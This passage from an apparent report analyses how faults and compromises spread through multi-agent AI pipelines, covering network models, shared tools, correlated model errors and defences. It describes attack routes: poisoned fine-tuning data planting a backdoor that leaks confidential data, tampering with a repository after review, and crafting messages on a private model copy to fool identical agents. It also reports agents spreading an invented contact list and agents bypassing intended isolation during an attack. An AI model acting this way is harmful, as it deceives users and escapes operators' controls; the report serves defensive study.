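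The mix of tasks also favoured the hierarchical systems. Faults lowered performance by 22.6 percent in programming but by only 4.7 percent in translation. Both hierarchical systems handled all four kinds of task, while one of the two chains and one of the two flat systems handled only programming.

In the newer study, the advantage of flat teams came almost entirely from the stage where an agent hands its evidence to whoever verifies the result or makes the decision. When that message failed to arrive, flat teams succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the other two structures. When it arrived damaged, the advantage was about 42 points. When the fault was in an earlier request or observation, the difference was less than 0.7 points. The verifier in a flat team could get the evidence by another path, but Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the same fault reached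 every path.

Changing the structure to a flat team also rescued more failed runs than changing the model did, 19 to 27 percent compared with at most 4.5 percent. But these faults occurred in transmission, and the sender's original evidence was sound. A second path does not help if a compromised sender sends the same falsehood along both.

Agents often failed to notice damaged messages even when there was no attacker. When part of a message was missing, 76.2 percent of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning, compared with 20.7 percent for all faults. An agent must recognise that its evidence is incomplete before it looks for another copy.

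### What an added link brings

Much of the disagreement about density arises because studies differ in which agents gain links. In the GPT-3.5 teams, adding links gave every agent more readers, including the manipulated one. In the earlier comparison of a star with a fully connected network, only the honest agents gained links, and accuracy fell half as much in the fully connected network as in the star.

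The naming game and the social media simulation also differ in whether density increases exposure. In the naming game, agents had no more encounters when fully connected than when each had four neighbours, much like the fixed budget in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. In the social media simulation, each additional sharing contact prompted a new decision. One would therefore expect density to be more dangerous in the simulation, and for most posts it was.

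The content of the new message matters most when agents need to establish a fact. A majority vote becomes more accurate only if the added sources err independently, so a link that brings a repeated answer adds little. Copies of one model may make the same errors even without communicating. Suppose the billing company worries about a false exchange-rate recommendation. The direct link from the first researcher to the reviewer, discussed earlier, would help against a compromised coder but not against a compromised researcher. To guard against a compromised researcher, the second researcher could look for an exchange-rate service separately, with a different search tool, and send its findings to the reviewer.

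## Shared tools, models and infrastructure as the second network

A second research agent protects against a compromised first one only if the two use different search tools. Most agents also share tool servers, software packages, credentials and memory stores, and they often run on the same base model, the large language model that produces their output. This shared layer is the part of an agent pipeline that most resembles the second network in the percolation models.

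This second network may also matter more in practice than messages between agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and other companies for the Australian government. They found that companies rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, except in coding systems where one agent directs several workers. But agents that serve different people in the same company can affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code, which a count of message links would miss.

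### The two layers of the billing pipeline

The upper layer consists of the six agents and the nine links between them. The lower layer contains the search tool, the repository and, if all the agents run on the same model, that base model. Five dependency links join the workers to the two tools. A shared base model adds six more and raises the coupling strength q from 5/6 to 1.

The table shows what each component can do to the agents if work only moves forward.

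| Component | Agents that stop at once if it crashes | Agents that a compromise can reach | Remaining protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | 2 | 5 | The reviewer's tests |
| Repository | 3 | 3 | None after approval |
| Base model | 6 | 6 | No independent reviewer |

A compromised search tool reaches both researchers and, through them, the coder, the reviewer and the publisher. Compromising one researcher would reach four of these five agents, so attacking the tool adds only the second researcher. The larger gain for the attacker is that the second researcher now confirms the false result instead of contradicting it.

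The repository reaches the fewest agents but may be the best target. An attacker who controls it can alter the software after the reviewer has approved it, and the publisher will release the altered version, so the attack doesn't require deceiving any agent.

An attacker can compromise a base model through its training data. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, who poisoned a small part of the data used to fine-tune a model. The resulting backdoor survived further training and leaked confidential information with a success rate above 80 percent. Every agent built on such a model would have the same backdoor.

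On average, a compromise reaches 4.7 agents if the attacker picks one of the three shared components at random, and 3.3 if they pick one of the six agents at random. The best targets of each kind, the base model and the planner, both reach all six. Choosing the target well therefore gains an attacker less in the shared layer, where even a poor choice does a lot of damage. However, these figures count only the agents in this pipeline, and the same base model may serve thousands of other pipelines.

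### Most of these dependencies run one way

The search tool, the repository and the base model would keep running if every agent crashed. A crash in these shared systems therefore spreads to the agents once and does not spread back, as in the one-way percolation model, where the working part of the network shrinks gradually.

One-way dependence can still make a system very fragile if each agent needs several components. Take a large random network of agents with mean degree k, in which each agent needs s components chosen at random from a large pool. If a fraction t of the components works, an agent has all it needs with probability t^s. The working part S then satisfies

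$$S = t^{s}\,(1 - e^{-kS}), \qquad t_c = k^{-1/s}.$$

With k = 4, the threshold is 0.25 if each agent needs one component, 0.50 if it needs two and 0.63 if it needs three. The last figure is slightly worse than the 0.614 for two networks with one-to-one mutual dependence. The decline stays gradual for any number of components, because failures do not spread back to the lower layer. The coupling strength q does not measure this fragility, since it is 1 whether each agent needs one component or ten.

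### How agents close the loop

Some agents also write to, supply or repair the components they use, so their failures can spread back to the lower layer. Crashes and compromises spread back under different conditions.

| What the agents do | If an agent crashes | If an agent is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Write to shared memory | The store keeps running, so the one-way result applies | Later readers may adopt the false entry |
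| Publish software packages | Existing versions still work, so the one-way result applies | Later installations may spread the corrupted package |
| Maintain the tools they use | The tool may fail at its next fault, so mutual dependence applies | Every user of the tool is exposed |

Only maintenance creates the mutual dependence that can produce a sudden collapse. If every agent needs a tool, the partial-coupling model of Parshani and colleagues predicts an abrupt collapse once more than about a fifth of the tools need an agent to keep them running. Even then, the model would exaggerate the speed of the collapse, because an unmaintained tool can work for months, long enough for an operator to restart the agent. The model also assumes that tools fail when they lose contact with the main group of tools, but few do.

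For compromises, the right comparison is with contagion. Suppose that a corrupted agent corrupts on average u shared items, such as files or packages, and that each corrupted item corrupts v agents. One corrupted agent then leads to

$$R = uv$$

others per round trip through the lower layer. If agents can only read from the lower layer, u is zero and so is R, however many agents read each item. If each corrupted agent writes three false entries, and each entry has five readers who believe it with probability 0.1, then R is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the corruption can grow as long as each entry finds new readers.

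A mistake spread this way in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. According to the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025 and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named like an exported mailing list. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. They say that the belief spread without any message. The file did spread it that way, but o3's request to Claude Sonnet was a message, so the mistake spread through both messages and shared files.

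Agents can affect each other this way even when they aren't allowed to communicate. CBS News (2026), in an explainer on AI swarms, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか* (TECH+, 2026) reports that the operators had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but the agents exchanged information through shared infrastructure. These agents would have had a mean degree of zero in a diagram of the intended message links.

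Agents also write a growing share of the tools that other agents use. Many of these tools run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from late 2024 for connecting agents to outside software. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked 177,000 such tools. Reid and colleagues cite its finding that signs of AI authorship on MCP servers rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. The study dates AI authorship from the first labelled evidence in a server's code repository, so part of the rise could reflect more consistent labelling. A compromised agent can corrupt the tools it writes, but a finished tool doesn't depend on that agent to keep running.

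### A small layer at the centre

Between two and six agents depend on each of the billing pipeline's three components, while no agent depends on more than two components. This imbalance is typical when many agents share a few tools, and it affects how much an attacker gains by choosing targets.

In *Interplay of intra- and inter-dependence affects the robustness of network of networks*, Singh and Sinha (2019) studied networks with layers of unequal size. They divided 500 nodes into two layers, kept the mean degree at 10, and varied the layers' sizes and the share of links between them. In the most uneven case, the layers had 100 and 400 nodes. When links between these layers were 100 times as likely as links within them, nodes in the small layer averaged about 25 links and nodes in the large layer about 6, which made the small layer's nodes the hubs of the whole network.

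| Network | Nodes to remove at random | Nodes to remove, best-connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal layers | about 90% | about 50% |
| Layers of 100 and 400, mostly linked to each other | about 90% | about 20% |

The last figure follows from the study's settings. Removing the entire small layer takes out 20 percent of the nodes and leaves the others with an average of about 0.24 links each, too few for a giant component. Singh and Sinha report only that this network can break up sooner than a scale-free network, which broke up after losing about 40 percent of its nodes. The networks in both rows have the same number of nodes and links, so the attacker's extra advantage comes entirely from how the links are distributed.

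Despite the study's title, its links between layers are ordinary connectivity links. A node fails only if the attacker removes it or it loses contact with the largest group, and failures don't spread through dependencies. An agent that needs a particular tool is more vulnerable than such a node. Losing the search tool stops the researchers' work even though they still have the base model and can still message the coder. The study therefore probably underestimates the damage from losing a few shared tools, and it doesn't cover compromise.

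Singh and Sinha's practical advice, to give extra protection to the few central nodes, fits agent pipelines better than their thresholds do. It should work better here than defending hubs did in mutually dependent networks, because a shared tool does not depend on another node whose failure would bring it down, at least until agents begin to maintain it.

### One integration, more than 700 organisations

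The theft of credentials from Drift in August 2025 shows how widely the compromise of a single shared component can spread. Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to their accounts with other services, such as the customer database Salesforce. Each connection uses an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program act in another without a password.

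*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the attack. Between about 8 and 18 August, the attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce's own platform to do this. They also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

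A Google analyst explained in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that one token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation that used Drift. The law firm alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* traces the tokens to an intrusion into Salesloft's development platform between March and June. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

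Breaking into Drift exposed several hundred organisations that had no links to one another, whereas breaking into one customer at random would have exposed only that customer. Adding or removing links among the customers would have made no difference. The attackers also did not need to persuade an agent of anything, so a better reviewer would not have helped.

The damage at first spread only from Drift to its customers. But Larsen and colleagues describe the attackers searching the stolen data for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, any of which could give access to more systems. A theft can therefore spread through credentials much as a false claim spreads through messages.

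### Copies of one model are weak checks on each other

Unlike other shared components, a base model also shapes how an agent judges what it reads. If the coder and the reviewer run on the same model, an error that seems reasonable to one is likely to seem reasonable to the other. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that this kind of failure looks like successful confirmation to an operator.

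Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Pairs gave the same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models are both wrong, comparing their answers reveals the error only if the answers differ. On Helm they would differ 40 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent under random guessing, and on HuggingFace 58 percent compared with 87. (Both *Scaling Sameness* and the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues apply Helm's 60 percent agreement rate to more than 350 models, but it comes from the 71 models on Helm.) Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people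 would also choose them more often. It is still the relevant baseline for a designer who counts two models as independent checks.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a company or an architecture. They also did so more often if they were more accurate, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a shared company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation raised it by about 13. This is not a reason to choose a less accurate reviewer, because more accurate models are also wrong together less often. But when two accurate models do fail together, their agreement is especially misleading. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection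 between them.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as reviewers by having them mark other models' answers. Each reviewer gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Scores were often inflated more when both models came from the same company.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was tested against an attacker. Kim and colleagues cite parallel work by Goel and colleagues that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. These findings give little reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve.

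Shared errors also change the contagion calculation, which treats each agent's decision to adopt a claim as independent. Suppose a false message goes to ten agents, each with a 10 percent chance of adopting it. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agent adopts the claim is 65 percent, and there is almost no chance that all ten do. If the agents are copies that always respond alike, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten adopt it and a 90 percent chance that none does. The average number of agents that adopt the claim is one in both cases.

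The average is a fair guide to accidental errors, but an attacker can test different wordings on a private copy of the same model and send only one that works. If all ten agents were identical, that message would corrupt every one of them. Real copies are less uniform because their instructions differ and their output is somewhat random. Still, sharing a model probably raises the attacker's advantage over an accident more than it raises the average damage from accidents.

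### Reducing the dependence, and what it costs

Designers can lower q by giving agents a fallback. If at least a quarter of the agents in a random network with k = 4 could work without any shared component, the network would keep a giant component even if the entire lower layer failed. But a fallback has to cover everything an agent needs. Saved documents let the researchers work through a search outage but not a base model outage, so q stays at 1 when the model is counted as a shared component.

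A backup tool meant for crashes may not help against compromise. A compromised search tool keeps returning results, so nothing triggers a switch to the backup. If the researchers merge the results of both tools and accept everything, the backup gives the attacker another way in. An attacker who controls only the backup could also crash the main tool to force the switch. The backup protects against compromise only if the researchers compare the two sets of results and stop when they conflict, which takes time and halts some legitimate work.

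Separate credentials limit what an attacker can do with a stolen one, but they don't lower q, because each agent still needs the service behind its credential. In the billing pipeline, the designers could let the coder write to the repository, restrict the reviewer to reading and approving, and let the publisher read only approved versions. This would cut the number of agents that can alter the code from three to one. It would also lower u, the number of shared items that a corrupted agent can corrupt, which weakens the return path without removing any tool.

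Separate credentials create more work, because each one has to be issued, renewed and revoked. They are useful only if stealing one doesn't help an attacker get the rest. In the Drift theft, customers had their own tokens, but one stolen token gave access to all the others. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report also recommends that tool publishers sign their releases cryptographically, so that agents can check where a tool came from. Signatures protect against impostors, but an intruder inside the publisher's development platform may still be able to get a malicious release signed.

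Using different base models only partly reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on HuggingFace, two models of average accuracy agree on errors about 54 percent of the time if they share a company and an architecture, and about 40 percent if they share neither. Random guessing would produce 13 percent agreement, so choosing unrelated models removes only about a third of the excess. On Helm, choosing a different company removes less than a tenth.

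A second model can also make outages more common. If each model is unavailable 1 percent of the time and the pipeline needs both, it will be down about 2 percent of the time. To avoid this, designers must make every agent able to run on either model and test it on both. *Scaling Sameness* adds that diversity may make individual agents less consistent and less efficient.

A second model is much more useful in an agent that checks work than in one that supplies a necessary part of it. If the two researchers use different models and the coder needs a correct answer from each, an attacker can succeed by fooling either model, but if the coder and the reviewer use different models, a malicious message must get past both. Even then the protection is limited. The AI Village agents ran on models from different companies, and they still spent four days looking for a list that didn't exist.
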